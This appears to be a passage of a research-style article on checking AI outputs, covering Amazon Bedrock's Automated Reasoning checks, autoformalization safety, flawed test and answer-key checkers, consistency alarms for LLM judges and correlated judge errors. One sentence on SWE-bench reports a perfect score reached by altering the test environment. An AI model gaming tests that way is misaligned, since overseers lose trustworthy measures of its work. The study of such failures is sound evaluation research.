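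When an answer contains several claims, the worst finding becomes the overall result, and AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as the worst. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, ARc only returns findings and does not block anything itself. The customer's software then sends the answer, asks the user for more information or has the chatbot revise it.

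### A park ticket for $35.40

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the method with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee in credits, which the park sells in packs of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1 at the gate. Visitors who use credits get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to everything the visitor spends.

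A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that it is not. The low-season fee is $37.50. Without credits, the visitor pays

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75,

which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the smaller discount raises the fee to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. Fifteen credits cover $15 of this and cost $9, so the visitor pays

(38.125 − 15 + 9) × 1.10 = $35.3375,

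which leaves about six cents. The chatbot's answer is wrong if the visitor buys credits.

It is easy to miss this, because credits look like a bad deal and in smaller amounts they are:

| Credits | Fee before tax | Price of credits | Rest of fee, in cash | Total with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.50 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $38.125 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.7375 |
| 10 | $38.125 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.5375 |
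| 15 | $38.125 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.3375 |

A fourth pack would exceed half the fee, so exactly three packs will get the visitor in. Bayless and colleagues also asked two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's answer. Both correctly calculated $35.75 and approved the answer. They dismissed credits because the discount was smaller, without working out the total.

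ARc's verdict is Satisfiable. The premises contain no information about credits, and the rules allow both a case in which the visitor gets in and one in which the visitor doesn't. The solver gives an example of each. In the example where the visitor gets in, the visitor buys three packs and has $23.18 left for the fee after setting aside the tax, slightly more than the $23.125 needed.

So even this checker generates something, here a plan for getting into the park, because showing that a conclusion does not follow requires a counterexample. A Valid verdict means that no counterexample exists, and ARc supports it by listing the rules that exclude one. Bayless and colleagues say that a third party could use these rules to derive the verdict again with a different program.

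### How often ARc is right

Bayless and colleagues tested ARc on 522 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these, 349 were correct. They made most of the other 173 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition the answer depended on or changing "yes" to "no". Nobody reviewed the rules that ARc extracted from the documents. The results cover 1,566 decisions, three per answer, but the researchers do not explain why.

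| | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 163 | 884 |
| Other answers | 13 | 506 |

ARc's reported soundness is 99.2%, because only 13 of its 1,566 decisions were false acceptances. But it accepted just 176 answers, so those 13 were 7.4% of its acceptances. It also accepted only 15.6% of the correct answers.

Dividing by all decisions lets a checker score well by accepting very little. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%, and one that accepted only fifteen answers, all of them wrong, would still score 99.04%, above the 99% target that Bayless and colleagues set. A checker that accepted everything would score 67%, because two-thirds of the answers were correct. A company can use soundness to estimate how often a customer will receive a wrong answer with ARc's approval, provided that its chatbot is wrong about as often as the answers in the test set. But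 a customer who has received an approved answer needs to know what share of approved answers are right.

By that measure, ARc was no better than some simpler methods:

| Method | False acceptances | Soundness | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations that all agree | 13 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 22 | 98.6% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
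| Three unanimous model judgments, using the policy | 26 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| Three unanimous model judgments, using ARc's rules | 18 | 98.9% | 93.5% | 24.7% |
| RefChecker | 245 | 84.4% | 78.9% | 87.6% |

Requiring three translations to agree cut ARc's false acceptances from 22 to 13, but it also cut correct acceptances from 332 to 163. The answers it still accepted were no more likely to be correct. This suggests that, at least on this test, disagreement between translations is a poor guide to which acceptances are wrong.

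Language-model judges did slightly better than ARc on both of the last two columns, without a solver, when they read the rules ARc had extracted instead of the original policy. The solver's clearest advantage here is that it produces a derivation people can inspect. RefChecker, a tool that compares individual claims with a source document, makes the opposite trade-off, accepting most of the correct answers but also nearly half of the others.

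ARc did much better after people had corrected the rules, but the evidence comes from one airline's refund policy and 62 decisions. Before this review, which took several hours of work, ARc accepted 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 others. Afterwards, it accepted 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. Eighteen is a small sample, since a checker that wrongly accepted 15% of such answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on it. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the questions were new.

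All but one of the paper's authors work for AWS, and no later test of ARc's accuracy seems to have appeared. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a customer's rules. But AWS says in its documentation that the translation may contain errors and that the solver's result is reliable if the translation is correct.

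### What the solver takes on trust

A proof connects formulas to each other, and someone still has to establish that the formulas mean what the text means. Let M\*, P\* and C\* stand for the actual meaning of the policy, the premises and the conclusion. An acceptance is right if every step in this chain holds:

M\* ∧ P\* ⊨ M ∧ P ⊨ C ⊨ C\*

The solver establishes only the middle step. The first step holds if the translated rules and premises are no stronger than the originals, and the last holds if the translated conclusion is no weaker than the original. A translation that meets these conditions is safe even if it is inexact. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), another paper from AWS, defines a safe translation this way. It calls a formula "necessary" if it is no stronger than the original and "sufficient" if it is no weaker.

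Rules that are too broad lead to false acceptances. The airline's policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Much later, it makes an exception for passengers whom the airline refused to board. ARc turned both passages into rules but failed to mark the second as an exception to the first. When ARc checked a test answer that allowed a refund for a passenger denied boarding, the rules contradicted each other, ARc returned Impossible, and the reviewers found the problem. If ARc had missed the exception altogether, the rules would not have contradicted each other. The solver would have returned Invalid for this correct answer and Valid for the false answer that the passenger gets no refund.

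Missing variables can have the same effect. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the rule about notes also covers fake ones, and ARc may return Valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, but the customer's software has to check that list.

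Rules that claim too little lead to false rejections. One of AWS's sample rules makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave after more than 12 months:

isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a rule says that people with more than 12 months' service are eligible, and a chatbot tells someone with three months' service that they are not. The checker would return Satisfiable, even though most readers would agree with the chatbot, because the rule doesn't cover people with shorter service. To get Valid, someone has to add a rule that nobody else is eligible. Leaving out a general rule makes the checker more cautious, but leaving out an exception makes it approve things it shouldn't.

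Sometimes a rule is too ambiguous to have a single correct translation. Under the airline's policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours. The policy doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. A language model can translate the rule either way, but only the airline can decide which reading applies.

Acar and Goldweber tested how often translations are too loose, which is the dangerous kind of error. In one example, the requirement is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate "authenticated" as having any valid credential, such as an API key (a secret code that identifies a program), or as also having a verified connection and a signed token. If the company meant the stricter version, enforcing the looser one lets in requests it wanted to keep out.

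In this method, a solver orders the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest. To find one that is safe to enforce, the method starts with a strict formula and considers each looser one in turn. A language model decides whether the additional cases the looser formula allows would still meet the original requirement. The only dangerous mistake is wrongly accepting a formula, because if the model wrongly rejects one, the result is only stricter than necessary.

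The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on 20 security requirements, with experts judging the results. Their method was safe in all 20 cases. Choosing the formula that the most translations agreed on was unsafe in 25%. Asking the same language model about each whole formula, instead of about the difference between two formulas, was also unsafe in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. ARc requires full agreement by default, which is stricter than a majority vote, so its rate of unsafe results may well be lower. But the study shows that several models can settle on the same wrong formula. In a further 152 requirements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe results from their own method. The true number may be higher, because they checked by hand only the results that another language model had flagged.

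*Position* (2026), which advocates combining language models with symbolic solvers, takes a more favourable view. It argues that a sound solver still certifies whatever it accepts, even when a translator supplies the input. Its example is a system that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, certified every accepted step. But miniF2F supplies its problems as formal statements. A customer's question about a refund comes in ordinary language, so the verdict also depends on the translation.

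Other developers limit what they claim. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) presents a system that tests its own translations, but warns that a qualified expert should review even those that pass before they are used in safety-critical work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that compares an AI agent's tool calls, the structured commands through which the agent acts, with a policy that people have reviewed. This should leave much less prose to translate while the system is running, but the guarantees still depend on the formal specification and on trusted inputs.

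### Answer keys, unit tests and proofs

A specification can also fail to match its purpose when no language model is involved. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. Many of these checkers compare a final answer with an answer key. They seldom accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one because its form is unexpected, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2".

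Gupta and Joshi cite work by Huang in which at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accepted were correct. The checkers accepted 86–93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. Xu audited about 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct.

Small differences in settings have large effects. One audit in the survey rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. The answer key may also be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming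 problems.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, more often err by accepting wrong programs. They cannot try every input, so a faulty program may pass if it works on the few they include. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, about 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. But added tests can also reject correct programs. Researchers examined programs that passed the original tests for MBPP, another problem set, but failed an extended set of tests, and found that only about half were actually wrong.

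Tests for repairs to real software can reject correct repairs and accept wrong ones. *Veritas* recounts how, in 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of such repairs. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks, and a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. Someone also scored 100% without solving any task, because the submitted code could alter the environment in which the tests ran.

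Tests written by language models tend to be too strict. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair. *Veritas* found the same tendency in its own generated checkers, which accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark's official checkers more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong work. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends more on what it tests and who wrote it than on its type.

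Proof checkers leave the least room for error in the check itself. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement expresses the intended problem. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so Lean will correctly accept a worthless proof. ARc tests for this with its Impossible verdict. Gupta and Joshi summarise an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true, which raised models' scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them. In another study, a system translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

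### Accepting less to be right more often

A checker can make its acceptances more reliable by abstaining whenever its check is incomplete. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a checker for hardware assertions, which are formal statements of how a circuit should behave. A language model writes an assertion from an English description, and the checker compares it with a reference assertion known to be right.

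The checker first assumes the reference and tests whether the new assertion must hold, then assumes the new assertion and tests whether the reference must hold. It reports equivalence only if both tests succeed. Suppose the reference requires a circuit to acknowledge each request within one to three clock cycles. An assertion that requires one or two cycles is stricter, so it entails the reference, but not the reverse. The checker reports a one-way relation, which is the distinction Acar and Goldweber draw between formulas that are too strong and too weak.

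The checker simulates a limited number of clock cycles, so it can't settle assertions that a circuit will "eventually" respond, with no deadline, and it abstains on all of them. Among 379 assertions from one language model, the checker declared 144 equivalent to the reference, and JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, agreed on all 144. Full agreement would be unlikely if the true error rate among the checker's acceptances were above about 2%.

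The checker missed some correct assertions. JasperGold accepted assertions that the checker had rejected, declined to judge or found to match in only one direction. In Zou and colleagues' main results, JasperGold passed about 71% of the same model's assertions on one benchmark and 83% on the other, which suggests that the checker accepted roughly half of the correct ones. The audit covers only one version of one model. Since the checker needs a reference assertion, it works only where somebody has already written the correct translation.

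## What can consistency reveal when no correct answer is known?

When no correct answer is known, an evaluator can still compare answers with each other. Suppose a chatbot says in one reply that nurse A worked last night and in another that A was off. We know that at least one reply is wrong without seeing the rota. Now suppose it says both times that A worked, and adds that A arrived at eight and handed over to C in the morning. This account is consistent, but if B was on duty instead, all of it is false.

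A contradiction therefore proves that there is an error somewhere, while a lack of contradictions doesn't prove that anything is true. (Consistency with a written policy, which ARc tests, is worth more, because someone has vouched for the policy.)

### Two judges and ten items

Corrada-Emmanuel's "logic of unsupervised evaluation" applies consistency checks to judges, meaning people or models that grade others' work. It works out which scores the judges themselves could have, using only how they agreed and disagreed and no answer key.

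Suppose two judges each answer yes or no to ten items and disagree on four. On each of those four, exactly one judge is wrong, because there are only two possible answers. On the other six, the judges are either both right or both wrong. If they are both wrong on k items, then

total errors = 4 + 2k.

The judges therefore make at least four errors between them. They can't both score above 80%, because then each could make at most one error. They could both score exactly 80%, or one could be perfect and the other score 60%. If a user requires every judge to score at least 90%, the disagreements prove that at least one has fallen short, and this can trigger an alarm.

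If the judges agree on all ten items, they must have the same score, but that score could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the alarm does not go off at any threshold.

When two judges disagree on a share d of the items, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. This holds however many possible answers there are. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that human experts agreed about 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two chatbot responses, so a pair of these experts can't average more than about 90% accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that anyone who publishes an answer key made by disagreeing experts should also report how accurate those experts could be.

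### Working from totals

Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstrations use even less information, namely how often each judge gave each answer. Suppose a judge says yes to four items and no to six. Let Y be the number of items whose correct answer is yes, a the number of correct yes answers, and b the number of correct no answers. The judge wrongly said no to 6 − b items, and the correct answer to each of those is yes, so

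Y = a + (6 − b).

With ten items there are 286 possible combinations of Y, a and b. The limits a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 6 reduce these to 210, and the equation reduces them to 35. For example, Y = 7, a = 3 and b = 1 can't all be true. If only one of the judge's six "no" answers was correct, the other five were wrong, so the judge said "no" to five of the seven items whose correct answer is "yes". That leaves only two correct "yes" answers, so a can't be 3.

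For each possible mix of correct answers, the alarm program tests whether every judge could beat the threshold on every type of item without violating the constraints. The alarm goes off if no mix allows this. All the constraints are linear, so standard optimisation software can run these tests. *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, reports that the calculation takes less than a second.

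The paper demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was the combined vote of the benchmark's authors:

| Grader | First response better | Second response better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

At least one of the two graders, GPT-4 or the authors, must have been right on no more than two-thirds of the comparisons of some type (first response better, second response better, or tie). If both had done better than that on every type, the first response could be better in at most five comparisons, because GPT-4 chose it only four times. The second could be better in at most 14, because the authors chose it ten times, and at most four could be ties, because GPT-4 declared three. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons.

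Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stronger result, that the alarm would go off at any threshold above 46%. This appears to be a mistake. If the correct answers were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of every type without breaking any of the paper's constraints. An alarm based on these totals and set at 50% would therefore have missed that GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, judged by the votes of human experts.

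Totals can also hide disagreements completely. Two judges who each say yes to five of ten items have the same totals even if they chose different items. Corrada-Emmanuel explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) that detecting this requires comparing the answers item by item.

The alarm never goes off falsely if the test has a correct answer key, but it can't identify which judge failed. If some questions have no right answer, the fault may lie in the test. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) recommends treating a proposed answer key as one more judge when the key may be wrong or someone may have tampered with it. An alarm then shows that the key and the judges can't all be as accurate as required.

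### Checking one model against itself

A single model can also contradict itself across related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for rules that the correct answers must follow even when nobody knows those answers. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through.

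They tested two OpenAI models on questions about future events. The table gives the share of cases with a serious violation, which they defined as one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of running totals never fall, and forecasts of record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
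| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last rule is a form of Bayes' rule, and each side equals the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on the simpler rules but only slightly better on this one.

Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In some positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, but it changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Such failures were rare, but a search designed to find them found up to nine times more than random sampling did, so a model that passes a random set of checks may still fail many others.

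Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and measured violations by the profit that a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that candidate wins. A trader can sell it one ticket for each candidate, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. The profit is guaranteed whoever wins. (The paper's own measure uses a more complicated kind of market, in which the same error matters more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.)

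A model failed the test of opposites on a question if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024 that is now old, failed on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles.

A forecaster can pass many of these checks without knowing anything. Suppose it answers 50% to every question. An event and its opposite then add up to 100%, and rewording never changes the forecast. In fact, this forecaster satisfies seven of the ten rules. It fails rules such as

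P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B),

because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

This may help explain why some checks predict accuracy much better than others. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. For the rule above, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on those from news articles. For opposites, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, models that violated the opposites rule more tended to forecast slightly better. The study tested few models, and better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent.

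Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations involving opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model's answers were no more consistent across reworded questions or with Bayes' rule.

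### Nine judges, about two votes

Agreement between judges can be evidence that an answer is right, but only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the judge accepts the answer, the chance rises to 97.3%. If a second judge with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently and also accepts, the chance rises to 99.7%. But if the second judge always copies the first, the chance stays at 97.3%.

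Language models are somewhere in between. A common way to measure this is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts as a full vote, and if ρ is 1, they count as one vote altogether.

Gupta and Joshi mention in their survey that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The finding comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives

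9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

At this correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. With independent judges, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm would not help with those 29 pairs, because it relies on disagreement between judges.

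Some of the pairs are ambiguous, and a judge who disagrees with most people may have a reasonable interpretation. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, a benchmark where judges choose the better of two responses, it had 1.99. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks. That comparison may favour people, because their own votes determined which answers counted as correct.

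Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges. The methods that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

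Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but newer models seem to share more of their errors, not fewer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on the same 400 comparisons from a newer version of RewardBench:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
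| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 rarely made mistakes, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors in the benchmark may account for part of this, because accurate judges will all appear to make the same mistake when the answer marked correct is wrong.

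Adding the small models doubled the six frontier judges' effective votes, because small and large models tend to fail on different items. But the panel of eleven was less accurate than the three best judges, since the small models made many more mistakes. The paper's introduction says that the mixed panel votes most accurately, but that is true only on its other benchmark, a set of safety comparisons. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' mistakes overlap, so it can't replace a measure of how often they are right.

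### The cost of a shared blind spot

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, calculates how many errors remain when several critics check each other's work. Let α be the share of answers that are wrong, and c the share of those wrong answers that fall in a blind spot common to all the critics. For the remaining wrong answers, let δ be the chance that at least one critic objects, and r the chance that an objection leads to the answer being corrected or rejected. Then

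errors remaining = α[c + (1 − c)(1 − rδ)].

Every wrong answer in the blind spot survives, which adds αc to the error rate. Any other wrong answer survives unless a critic objects and the objection succeeds. So even if δ and r are both 1, the error rate can't fall below αc.

For example, suppose 20% of answers are wrong and each critic independently catches 60% of the errors outside the blind spot. Suppose also that every objection to a wrong answer succeeds and that each critic objects to 5% of right answers.

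| Critics | Errors remaining if c = 25% | Errors remaining if c = 5% | Right answers that draw an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 2.2% | 14.3% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 37.0% |

With the larger blind spot, going from three critics to nine removes only one more percentage point of errors but raises the share of right answers that draw an objection from 14% to 37%. Keeping three critics and reducing the blind spot to 5% would remove more errors without adding false objections.

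Gutiérrez derives this result mathematically and does not measure it on real critics. It also assumes that corrections never introduce new errors. In practice, c is hard to estimate, because the critics raise no objection to the errors it counts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. (The model that wrote the answer may share them too, which is a problem even with a single judge.)

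Less similar judges would help somewhat. Kohli calculates that reducing the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the nine judges' effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. But judges that all lack the same fact will miss the same error, even if they reason very differently. Gutiérrez therefore recommends new sources of evidence, such as software tools, human expertise, formal checks and models with independent training data. On the ward, judges who see only the rota can't know that only C has the training for night three, but the staff training records would show it.

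## Can a model judge an answer it could not have found?

Often a single model has to judge an answer with no answer key and no other answers to compare. For instance, a company might ask a language model to grade a chatbot's answers to physics questions. The obvious standard of correctness is the model's own attempt at each question. If it has no other standard, it will be a poor judge of answers to questions it can't answer itself.

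Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turned this idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. They treat the judge as a hidden solver that works out its own answer and accepts the proposed one if the two match. The judge's competence, c, is the probability that its own answer is correct.

### The hidden solver

Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that the judge reaches its answer independently of the generator, and that a mistaken judge is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

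The judge accepts a correct answer whenever its own answer is also correct, which has probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c, and its wrong answer then matches the proposed one with probability 1/(k − 1), so it accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). With a competence of c = 0.6 and k = 4 possible answers, it accepts 60% of correct answers and 13.3% of wrong ones.

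Chen and colleagues use a statistic called AUC to measure how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

The judge in the example accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one with probability 0.6 × 0.867 = 0.52. It treats both answers the same way with probability 0.6 × 0.133 + 0.4 × 0.867 = 0.427. Its AUC is therefore 0.52 + 0.427/2, or 0.73. The same calculation for any judge that only accepts or rejects gives

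AUC = ½ (1 + share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted),

which is also its balanced accuracy. Substituting the two acceptance rates gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

For c = 0.6 and k = 4, this is 1/2 + 1.4/6, again 0.73.

The AUC exceeds 1/2 only if c is greater than 1/k, so the judge has to answer the question better than chance. The AUC is also higher when questions have more possible answers, because two models are then less likely to make the same mistake by chance. When answers are free text, k is effectively unlimited and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, which is 0.8 for the same judge.

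In practice, models don't make their mistakes independently. Let ρ be the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer because it has made the same mistake. Then

AUC = ½ (1 + c − ρ).

In the example, ρ is 0.133. But some wrong answers are more likely than others, such as the one a student gets by forgetting to convert minutes to hours, and models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ rises to 0.4, the AUC falls to 0.6. If ρ reaches 0.6, the judge accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, so it is useless as a judge even though it still answers most questions correctly. The formula with c and k therefore gives an upper limit, and a competence above 1/k is necessary for useful judging but doesn't guarantee it.

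### Scoring well without reading the answer

A judge can also have a high AUC without reading the answers, if it scores them by how easy the question is. Suppose a generator answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and gets it right once. A judge that gives every answer to the easy question the same high score and every answer to the hard one the same low score has an AUC of 0.90, because most of the correct answers belong to the easy question.

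Chen and colleagues remove this effect by comparing correct answers only with wrong answers to the same question. The judge in this example then has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

### Testing the limit

Chen and colleagues collected their data from a program that improves the written instructions for an AI agent. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, answers questions using each new version of the instructions, and the program keeps the version only if the answers score better against an answer key. The researchers had judges grade the same answers without the key, but the program did not use these grades. They measured each judge's competence separately by having it answer the questions itself.

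The table compares the results with the model's upper limit. The graduate science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. The agent answered each question only once, so the last two AUCs compare answers to different questions.

| Questions | Judge | Possible answers | Competence | Upper limit for AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Claude Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
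| Factual | Claude Sonnet | free text | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual | Claude Haiku | free text | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science | Claude Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science | Claude Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

On research mathematics, Sonnet answered only slightly more questions correctly than it would have by guessing, and its grades were no better than chance. On factual questions, its grades were usable. Its AUC there would have been 0.855 if answers to different questions had also been compared with each other, but 0.12 of that would have come from recognising easy questions.

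Haiku exceeded the limit on the science questions. This may be the same difficulty effect, which the researchers couldn't remove there. Or Haiku may grade better than it solves, because seeing a proposed answer and its reasoning helps it work out the solution. Chen and colleagues say that a competence of 0.66 while grading would account for the result, but their own formula gives 0.69. This explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, since a judge's competence while grading could account for almost any result above the limit.

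Haiku answered more of the factual questions correctly than Sonnet did, but it was clearly the worse judge of answers to them. Haiku was grading its own answers, so it may have repeated the mistakes it made when writing them. If shared mistakes explain the entire shortfall, ρ was about 0.37 for Haiku and 0.10 for Sonnet. But Haiku also graded its own answers to the science questions, and it did unexpectedly well there.

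Four judges from other developers showed a similar overall pattern. They answered 8–21% of the mathematics questions correctly and judged answers to them with AUCs of 0.31–0.57. On factual questions, they answered 33–80% correctly and had AUCs of 0.67–0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash answered 73% of the science questions correctly and had an AUC of 0.76 on them, but it answered 8% of the mathematics questions correctly and had an AUC of 0.31. Two smaller models, DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B, answered 37% and 42% of the science questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing, yet their grades were no better than chance.

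These AUCs all include the difficulty effect, and the paper doesn't compare them with the upper limit. Two of the factual results, 0.75 and 0.77, would exceed their limits of about 0.68 and 0.67. Subtracting the 0.12 found for Sonnet would bring both below their limits.

Published accuracy figures can overstate a model's competence, which matters when competence is used to choose a judge. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84.0% among those it finished, but 62.6% if the questions on which it ran out of space count as failures. On a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training, its accuracy was 54.7%. Most of the difference between 84.0% and 54.7% comes from leaving out unfinished answers, which tend to be on questions the model couldn't solve.

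### Putting the judge in charge

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a judge decided whether to keep each new version of the instructions. A judge passed their screening test if its AUC was reliably above 0.5. They compared the judges with the answer key and with random decisions, using three runs per method on factual questions and two on mathematics.

| Questions | Who decides | Final score | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
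|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 0.908 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.825 | 0 | 0.44 |
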